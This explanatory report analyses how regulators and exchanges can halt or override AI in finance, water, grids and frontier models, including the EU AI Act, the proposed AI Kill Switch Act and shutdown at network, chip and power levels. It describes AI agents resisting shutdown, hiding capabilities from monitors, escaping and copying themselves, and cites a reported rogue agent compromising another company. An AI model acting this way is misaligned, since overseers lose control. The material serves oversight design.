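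When each investor saw a slightly different, imprecise reading of θ, the language models became more orderly and adopted a common rule of redeeming below a certain reading, close to what theory predicts. The same change stopped the Q-learning investors from all acting together in the version without default risk, although they still redeemed too often when the readings were imprecise.

The bulletin suggests that circuit breakers may help to curb such runs, but its experiments did not include one. The game also has no share price or trading, so it can't show how these investors would behave as a market neared a 7% fall. The results do suggest that a pause would affect the two kinds of AI differently. A Q-learning trader that has learned to pull out will still try to do so 15 minutes later unless someone retrains or restricts it, while a language model can take account of news that arrives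 during the pause.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models in other simulated markets traded more calmly than people, pricing an asset close to its underlying value and showing only a slight tendency to create bubbles. But their strategies varied less than those of human traders, which matters in a crisis because sellers need buyers who disagree with them about the price.

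### Breeden's case for market-wide guardrails

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The danger grows if their objectives drift from those their owners or the public intended. Because she doubts that a human can be in every loop, she suggested that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability.

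Her speech raised several remedies without endorsing any. Markets could become more resilient to AI trading, or developers could build public-policy aims into the agents' objectives. Authorities might also need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

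The case for halting trading across a market is that individual firms may not see a fault. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that AI agents could add to market stress even when each works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A kill function like the one Knight needed would not help, because each firm's program would be making a defensible sale within its limits. Only an exchange or a regulator can see that hundreds of programs are making the same sale.

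Most firms have not yet given agents that much freedom. Business Quarter reports that in an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Fewer had agents that could act within defined restrictions (46%), with conditional autonomy (22%) or with broad autonomy (2%). These figures cover financial services in general, so the share of firms that let agents trade may be smaller. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while.

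Narrower forms of AI are already common in trading. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. The new concern is general-purpose agents that make their own plans and may share an underlying model. Evident's *Bank Full Monty*, an industry newsletter, found that 40 of 50 banks had at least one application powered by OpenAI. These banks share a supplier, but it doesn't follow that their trading would move together.

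Project Logos, a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, should provide direct evidence on how such agents behave together. The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building it with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. According to BIS's outline, *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare these models with managers that follow fixed rules and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The outline also lists stress tests and possible interventions among the project's aims.

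The project was still running in late November 2026 and had not yet produced results on halts. Breeden also pointed to the AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and universities that the Bank runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. The group is examining how to govern autonomous agents, but she reported no findings from it in her speech. The proposal for an AI circuit breaker is therefore based on an analogy with existing breakers and on simulations that did not include one.

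Logos could usefully compare several circuit breakers on the same simulated shock, for example by running it with no breaker, with the US thresholds, and with China's thresholds of 5% and 7%. If the language models know the rules, the researchers could see whether they start selling early. They could also vary how many of the managers use the same model, to test whether a threshold that suits a diverse market still works when most traders make similar decisions.

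### Danielsson's objection

The economist Jon Danielsson doubts that authorities could use a kill switch on financial AI. In *AI and financial stability* (2025), he argues that institutions may come to depend on AI to function, so turning it off could cause more disruption than the fault that prompted the shutdown. Many AI systems in different institutions also interact, and some may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

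Existing halts avoid much of this problem because they stop trades but leave the systems running. During the 15-minute halts of March 2020, a bank's software could still value its holdings, calculate its risks and prepare orders for the reopening. A firm's kill function can do the same if it stops a program from sending orders but keeps its analysis available to staff. Danielsson's objection is much stronger against an order to switch off a whole model, which might also run the bank's fraud checks and payments.

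The case against halting only AI traders is also strong. Such a halt would repeat the mistake of the flash crash, when market makers' programs stopped while everyone else could still sell. If machine learning is behind 60% to 70% of trading, an AI-only halt could remove most of the buyers during a fall. An exchange would also struggle to tell which orders came from an AI. Stopping every trader and reopening with an auction would be safer.

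Evasion is less of a concern when an exchange halts trading. The exchange runs the breaker on its own computers and refuses to match orders, so a trading program can't bypass it. But a program can use the published threshold to sell just before the market reaches it, which is the magnet effect again. Fast programs could strengthen this effect because they can all act in the seconds before a halt.

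Halts also protect only the markets they cover. A fund that can't sell shares during a halt may still have to repay investors or put up more cash against its loans, so it may sell bonds or foreign shares instead. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that circuit breakers and fast AI decisions can interact to make such disruptions worse. Banks' treasury departments, which manage their cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. In a crisis, their systems may call in loans and withdraw funding within hours, which exchanges can't pause.

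The same is true of bank deposits. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). An authority could freeze withdrawals, but customers couldn't pay rent or wages during the freeze, whereas most people hardly notice a 15-minute halt in share trading.

Danielsson proposes that central banks commit in advance to lend or intervene as soon as prices fall by a set amount. Publishing this commitment would give AI traders less reason to join a run that is profitable only if prices fall further. This is the opposite of the magnet effect, because the published threshold gives traders a reason to stay in the market. However, firms may take more risk if they expect a rescue, and some may try to push prices down to the trigger. Danielsson accepts that a badly designed facility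 would invite such gaming. He bases the proposal on economic reasoning and has not tested it with AI traders.

The dependence he describes is a bigger problem for a firm's own kill function than for a market-wide halt, because the firm may have to manage without its AI while the market stays open. When Knight's orders stopped, it still held billions of dollars of positions that somebody had to sell. A firm whose AI also calculates its risks and chooses its hedges would need a simpler way to do both. It could check whether it has one by running a drill in which it cuts off the AI's trading and staff try to close simulated positions before losses reach a fixed limit.

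## Override and fallback duties for operators of critical systems

Water and grid operators that install AI have few numerical limits to follow, unlike trading firms and driverless-taxi companies, which have industry-specific rules with limits in percentages and seconds. The operators' duties come mainly from general AI laws, official guidance and older rules on keeping essential services running. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the AI laws.

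### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI. In critical infrastructure, this means AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a part of a system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property.

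The dosing controller at the hypothetical water plant would probably qualify as high-risk, because a wrong dose could send dirty water to the town, but software that forecasts the plant's electricity bill would not. Share-trading programs are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle laws.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the listed uses include critical infrastructure. The EU postponed the duties because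 the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

No operator has to comply with these duties yet. Some may still not have to years after the duties take effect, because the Act generally exempts systems that were on the market before the start date unless their design later changes significantly. A private water company that buys a controller in early 2027, for example, could run it for years without having to comply.

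### Article 14: a stop that reaches a safe state

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the AI, and the deployer, which uses it (called the operator in earlier sections). The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

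A button that merely cuts the power would not satisfy Article 14's phrase "in a safe state" if stopping is dangerous. When an AI that balances an electricity grid is stopped, for example, the grid still needs balancing, so a safe stop has to pass the work to relays, a simpler controller or a control room. Article 14 does not specify which of these should take over or how quickly.

The provider can build the oversight measures into the system where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the operator to take. The measures must match the system's risks and autonomy. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is the only numerical requirement in the article.

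Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, is more cautious in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025). It usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, and it is wary of letting the system act first and having a person check afterwards. Its examples are an insulin pump, for which a doctor confirms each dose, and a program that proposes welfare payments. Both allow time for a check, whereas a person would have only about two seconds on a grid that has just lost a fifth of its power.

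Two of the guide's other recommendations suit critical infrastructure better. Every system, whatever its level of autonomy, should have a way to shut it down immediately, and the operator should have a business continuity plan for restoring the work the AI supported. The guide also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the AI deliberately gives some wrong answers in a test environment to check whether its overseers notice. The water plant could run an exercise in which a copy of its controller recommends half the correct dose. To pass, the operator would have to reject the advice and enter the right dose.

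### Article 15: a backup is optional

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. A flood that changes the river water changes the system's environment, so the duty covers at least some crises. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to make a system robust. A provider can choose another method, and the article does not require a dosing table, a second controller or a trained crew.

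Under the EU AI Act, the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That figure could mislead an operator in a crisis if it comes from ordinary conditions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. The wording is one difficulty, because an engineer cannot measure "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible". The Act leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

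Article 9 of the Act does require numbers. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand. These thresholds only determine whether a system passes its tests, but providers could also use the test results to set a limit for suspending it. If the dosing controller passes at up to 400 units of cloudiness and fails at 500, the provider could set 400 as the limit in the instructions.

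An older law, the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities, partly fills the gap on fallbacks. It requires the water, energy and transport companies that governments designate as critical to prepare for disruption and to consider business continuity measures, staff training and exercises. The directive does not single out AI, so a water company could have a good plan for a burst main but no plan for losing its AI controller.

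### Article 26: the duty to suspend

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the operator's own duties. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think using the AI as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend the AI and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the public authority.

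The Act takes its meaning of "risk" from product safety law, where the word means potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. Applying that threshold therefore takes judgement, and how much the operator needs depends on the instructions. Suppose the water plant is using the controller when the river rises past 400 units. If the instructions set 400 as the limit, the plant must stop using it, because the plant may use the controller only as instructed. If they set no limit, the supervisor has to decide during the flood whether the risk has become unacceptable.

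Article 26 also contains no explicit exception for cases where the fallback is worse than the AI. In a flood, an overworked operator using the dosing table might make more mistakes than the controller. The plant could then argue that the controller's risk is reasonable because the only alternative is worse, but it is unclear whether Article 26 allows that comparison. A supervisor who fears a fine may therefore suspend the controller even if the fallback is riskier. The Commission could prevent this by explaining in its guidelines how operators should weigh the fallback's risks against the AI's.

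The operator must also report serious incidents immediately. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude a day-long water cut, unless it caused one of the other harms. Authorities may therefore not learn about some failures that would help other operators prepare.

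Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law. Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the compliance firm Standard Intelligence. *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from myctrl.tools, lists the same maximum for providers under Article 15.

### Standards that leave the number to the provider

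Harmonised standards are meant to turn these general duties into engineering requirements. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, announced the first of these standards, which took effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how providers manage quality in every sector, so it would not be expected to set a threshold for suspending AI at a water plant.

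The standard on human oversight is more relevant but was still a draft in the autumn. Public comments on it closed on 7 October, according to DIN, the German standards body. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the draft's contents list, which includes clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, automation bias tests, the move to a safe state, and cases in which no person could intervene in time. The clauses deal first with identifying risk scenarios, then with reaction time, and then with choosing oversight measures. This order suggests that each provider will work out its own figure for reaction time.

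StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a separate draft standard on accuracy, which is also meant for all sectors. International standards describe the engineering in more detail. Sharma and Pursiainen cite two voluntary documents, a technical report on surrounding an AI controller with safety functions that do not use AI and a specification on transferring control and verifying that people can control the system.

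### The cyber agencies' guidance

In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. Operational technology is the software and equipment, such as pumps, valves and power-line circuit breakers, that control physical processes. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

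It is more specific than the AI Act about where each type of AI belongs. Models that predict from sensor data typically run close to the machinery, where they can detect a failing pump or help keep a process in a safe state. Large language models typically run in the company's business systems, and they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can produce false statements that sound plausible.

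The distinction between advising an operator and making safety decisions may be hard to maintain in a crisis. A language model that summarises 300 alarms for a tired operator has only an advisory role, but the operator may have no time to check the summary before acting on it. In that case, the model has in practice made part of the safety decision.

The agencies also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need to take over when the AI fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output by other means, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At the water plant, an operator could take a jar of river water and look at it. False alarms from the AI are also a risk, because they distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns.

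The joint guidance from CISA and its Five Eyes partners on AI in operational technology (OT) recommends that people approve potentially dangerous actions. Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems* quotes its call for failsafe mechanisms that let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance's closing section stresses detecting anomalies. The guidance also advises operators to include AI in their incident response plans and keep testing the models.

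In a fictional example from the guidance, a company sets measurable requirements before it buys an AI system. The software must predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with few false alarms and no more than 80% of the network's capacity in use. These requirements help the company decide whether to adopt the system. An operator could set limits for suspending it in the same way, such as a maximum number of false alarms a week.

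### NIST's framework and US state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Federal policy relies mostly on existing agency powers and voluntary standards, and states set many of the binding rules for particular uses, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

The main voluntary standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Under it, organisations should assign responsibility for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. They should also show that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the conditions it can handle. These provisions are nearly a complete crisis rule, with a trigger, an action and a responsible person, but the framework has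 no threshold because each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. NIST is working on guidance for critical infrastructure, which could add the detail that sectors need.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act gives the framework some legal weight. The law mainly restricts the state's power to limit people's use of computers, but it also covers critical infrastructure controlled by AI. Although the bill's title at introduction referred to shutdowns of such infrastructure, the final text requires only that the company deploying the AI develop a reasonable risk management policy afterward.

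The policy only has to consider NIST's framework, an international standard or another recognised framework, so a company could consider NIST's advice on deactivation and decide not to follow it. A plan that the company prepared under federal requirements also counts. Another weakness is that the company can write the policy after the AI is already running, so a flood could happen before the policy exists.

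State rules can be far more exact when they cover a single industry. California, for example, gives driverless-vehicle companies 30 seconds to answer an emergency official. Montana's law sets no similar time limit for how soon a person must be able to take over at a power station.

### Comparable duties in Asia

South Korea has the closest Asian equivalent to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. Companies that provide such AI must manage its risks, arrange human oversight and document these measures. A company that defies an official order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a power company. The government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

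China's most relevant duties come from cybersecurity law. Operators of critical information infrastructure, the networks and systems on which essential services depend, must back up important systems, write emergency plans, hold regular drills and assess their security risks at least once a year. The AI laws of Europe and South Korea do not explicitly require drills. However, China's rules were designed for cyber incidents, so an automated controller that wrongly estimates floodwater without any attack or network fault might never trigger the emergency plan.

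Japan and Singapore rely on softer measures. Prabhakar and colleagues describe a 2025 Japanese law that works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for companies. Singapore issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026 as part of a largely non-binding approach.

### The instruments side by side

In this table, a dash means that the main text sets no specific requirement.

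| Instrument | Who is bound | Trigger | Threshold | Fallback | Override | Testing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027 for critical infrastructure) | Providers and operators of high-risk AI | Reason to think that the AI may present a risk | – | Optional | Required, with a stop that reaches a safe state | Provider tests the AI before sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
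| Cyber agencies' guidance | Nobody | Anomalies or potentially dangerous actions | – | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended for AI models | – |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Performance inconsistent with intended use | – | AI should fail safely | Recommended | Regular safety evaluation | – |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Operators whose AI controls critical facilities | – | – | – | – | – | – |
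| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies providing high-impact AI | – | – | – | Human oversight | – | Up to 30 million won for defying a correction order |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Operators of critical information infrastructure | Cyber incident | – | Backups of important systems | – | Regular drills and yearly risk assessment | Up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases |

The threshold column is empty because no instrument in the table sets a number at which an operator must suspend its AI, or a maximum time for a person to take over. Only China's rules expressly require operators to hold drills. Montana's row is almost blank because its law requires only a risk management policy and does not specify what the policy must contain.

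Prabhakar and colleagues have developed a more formal way to make such comparisons. Their framework, published in August 2026, covers the European Union and seven countries: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Assessors evaluate all of a government's relevant laws, strategies and guidance together. They score each criterion on an ordered scale and must cite the provision that supports the score. They record legal force separately, since a voluntary guide may describe a practice in more detail than a law but impose no penalty on companies that ignore it.

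This method should make it harder for a government to get credit for an override mentioned only in a speech or press release. But the framework assesses only what policies provide on paper, not how well they are enforced or what they achieve. For example, a clear legal duty to install a stop button is evidence of good drafting, but not that anyone at the plant can use the button in time.

### General duties or set triggers

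The case for general duties is that critical systems differ too much for one numerical threshold to suit them all. The relevant measure is cloudiness at a water plant but frequency on a grid. The water plant in the earlier example has 40 minutes before harm occurs, while the grid has about two seconds. A single statutory takeover time would be impossibly short for the plant or uselessly long for the grid. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting human oversight, robustness and other controls to the level of risk. General duties can also still apply when the technology changes, whereas fixed thresholds need regular updating.

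Critics can reply that an override without a set trigger and regular drills may not work when it is needed. An operator could buy a controller with a stop button, name a supervisor and file the instructions, and nobody would learn until a flood that the supervisor needs 50 minutes to take over. The experiments and accidents described earlier show that people often lack the time, information or practice to use an override well. A vague duty is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can't easily prove that an arrangement isn't "appropriate" until it fails.

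*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' trade-off between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which are more informative but take much more effort. The extra effort seems worthwhile for a system that could cut off a city's water, but it would be harder to justify for every high-risk system on the EU's list.

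A rule can set numerical requirements without prescribing the technology, as the North American electricity reliability standard EOP-008 does. Grid operators that lose a control centre must be able to restore its functions through a backup within two hours. They must test this arrangement every year, and the test must include at least two continuous hours of running on the backup. The standard covers the loss of a control centre, not the suspension of an AI, but it includes the fallback, time limit and drill that the AI rules lack.

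A similar rule for AI could let each operator set its own suspension threshold but require evidence that it works. The water plant would register its limit of 400 units, its dosing table and its estimate of 40 minutes until harm. The regulator would approve the arrangement only after staff had taken over within 40 minutes in an unannounced drill.

These exercises would burden small utilities. A town with three water operators can't easily spare one, and a badly run drill could itself make the water unsafe. The regulator could let such a plant do most of its practice on a simulator and test the real handover once a year.

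## Government power to order an AI shutdown

Under most of the rules for critical systems, the company that runs an AI decides when to stop it. Several proposals from 2026 would let government officials order a stop whether or not the company agrees.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the director of CISA, its cybersecurity agency. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents went rogue during a security test and compromised another company's systems.

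The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices; offers that system to others through an online service or something similar; and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

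These conditions confine the bill to a few large companies. They leave out a smaller firm that runs an equally powerful model, and probably a developer that only publishes its model for others to download. DHS could extend the bill's coverage, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

DHS would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would only have to "consider" requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Lieu and Moran describe their bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system, but DHS could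 comply with the text without requiring any company to be able to throttle one.

In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although Lieu will then have more influence as chair of the House Democratic caucus.

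### What counts as losing control

DHS could issue an order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that a developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
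- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of the last kind. The AI might disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change its safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

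Only the second kind of incident requires any harm, so DHS could act before anybody was hurt. But a coding agent that switched off a safety check to finish a routine task might also qualify. The think tank RAND defines loss of control more narrowly, as a failure of human oversight that could have catastrophic consequences. Lieu and Moran rely instead on a requirement that each order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so in practice DHS would decide when a full shutdown was proportionate.

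The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the OpenAI incident began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that prompted it.

DHS could argue that the exemption for red-teaming does not cover an agent loose on another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agent has left that environment. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. DHS could rewrite the definition of a covered company, but it would have no express power to rewrite the definition of an incident. Congress could settle the matter by ending the exemption as soon as a system under test affects anyone outside the test.

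### From the order to the appeal

DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but it would not need a court's approval. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practical how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would audit or inspect the company to check compliance and send Congress a report on the incident.

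The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to reply. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before DHS had to answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't stop that court from pausing the order, but it sets no deadline for a ruling.

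A shutdown order under the bill would have no expiry date. The bill sets no standard for switching the model back on, and DHS would not have to say what the company must prove first. California also set no numerical standard when it banned Waymo from freeways, but it did tell the company which situations its cars had to handle.

The reporting deadline could also delay emergency orders, which are meant to be fast. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. DHS might hear sooner from a victim or another agency, but if it relied on the company, an order could come two weeks late.

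Fines could reach $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that annually from a model would lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown than it would pay in fines for ignoring one. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and that threat might matter more to the largest companies than the fine.

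### Other bills and orders

Some of the other proposals focus on installing a kill switch. Representative Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. According to his announcement, republished by Targeted News Service, the bill would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from CSET, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji include Senate bill 5417 among the recent proposals to require kill switches. They note that only some such proposals would also let officials order their use.

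California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". Federal law could limit a state's ability to use such a switch. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. A state could hardly order a timely shutdown without reports of incidents. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would let states keep rules more protective than the federal ones.

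A Senate draft would apply earlier in a model's life. It would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Blocking a model before release does little damage to users because nobody depends on it yet, but it can't deal with a fault that appears a year later.

Under Anthropic's proposal, which leaked in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That standard is much harder to meet than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, and the company would get its hearing before the block instead of after it.

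In May 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reported. The founder of the campaign group Control AI supported it, arguing that a country that can't shut down a dangerous model is not truly sovereign over AI. Because the amendment would cover data centres as well as models, the government could still act if a model's developer was abroad but the computers running it were in Britain.

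### Whether a court should decide first

The choice between the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft is largely about who bears the losses from delay. Suppose officials think there is a probability p that a model is out of control and doing harm worth H a day. If it were shut down, its users would lose D a day. A court takes T days to rule and always rules correctly.

If officials act first, users lose DT while the court deliberates. If officials wait, the expected harm is pHT. Acting first is better when

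pHT > DT, or equivalently p > D/H.

With H = $500 million and D = $50 million, officials should act before the court rules if p exceeds 10%. A slow court does not by itself change this threshold, because it makes both mistakes more expensive in the same proportion.

This calculation omits the fact that an AI agent that is spreading does more harm each day, and that after a week a shutdown may no longer work, which favours acting before a court rules. It also omits the risk that officials will overestimate p or deliberately overstate it, which favours waiting for a court, because a court that rules first can catch this before anyone loses service. Anthropic's standard could also be too strict for an unlikely disaster, because a judge might not call a 10% chance of a catastrophe tomorrow imminent, even though it might easily justify a shutdown.

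Congress could combine the two approaches by letting DHS act immediately but having each order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a court extended it. The government would then have to present its evidence within days, even if the company didn't sue.

### Where a stop can act

"Shutting down an AI" can mean anything from cancelling one password to cutting off a building's electricity. Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which an AI can be stopped, each under its owner's technical control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) arranges similar measures as a ladder and explains how each might fail. The table draws on both.

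| Where the stop acts | Who can carry it out | Narrow action | Broad action | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own system | The business using the AI | Cancel one agent's passwords | Disconnect every AI agent | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Access to the model | The developer or cloud provider | Suspend one account | Stop the model for everyone | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
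| The network | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centres | Block one internet address | Cut the links between many addresses | One missed route keeps the agent online |
| Chips and data centres | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the whole site | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| The electricity supply | The utility or grid operator | Cut off one site | Cut off several sites | Backup power keeps the computers running |

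CSET advises choosing the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. To do this, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, who owns the relevant switch, how to reach that owner, and how to check that the measure has worked. If a criminal is using a commercial model, suspending the account or blocking an internet address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, officials may need several broader measures at once and more coordination among the switches' owners.

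A narrow measure also lets officials act on weaker evidence. If a measure has a probability r of stopping the harm, the threshold in the earlier example becomes p > D/(rH). Suspending one account might cost $1 million a day and work half the time. With H still at $500 million, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 500) = 0.4%, compared with 10% for a full shutdown that always works. DHS could therefore suspend the account on an early warning and order a full shutdown only on stronger evidence. This is riskier if a failed first attempt gives an agent time to copy itself.

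Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could give orders only to the covered company involved in the incident, which may not be the company able to shut the AI down. If an escaped agent was running on rented computers at an unrelated data centre, the developer might have no way to stop it, and the bill gives DHS no separate power over the data centre.

### Why cutting the electricity would be slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could currently stop an escaped AI swiftly and legally by cutting the power. They consider this a weak fallback, even though it sounds like the one method that no software could resist. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go through the courts.

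Finding the system comes first. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped agent could be at any of a large number of sites, many of them smaller and less visible than the data centres where developers train their models. Some agents may also be able to move to new computers faster than anyone can find them. A power cut can work only if

detection + location + legal authority + disconnection + backup time < time the agent needs to move.

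Disconnecting a data centre from the grid could fail to stop an AI agent in time simply because the site has backup power. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If a site had diesel for 48 hours, the agent could run for two more days after even a perfectly executed disconnection, unless somebody could enter the site and stop the generators. Anyone able to do that could probably switch off the computers directly.

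The remaining obstacle is legal authority. Colgan and colleagues find that officials would face several legal and institutional uncertainties, and that the powers to force carriers to disconnect a network are ill-suited to the purpose, untested, or both. A court could order a data centre's operator to shut it down, but getting the order would take time. If an AI system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard these obstacles. The researchers are more concerned with a moderately dangerous system, where officials would still feel bound by the law.

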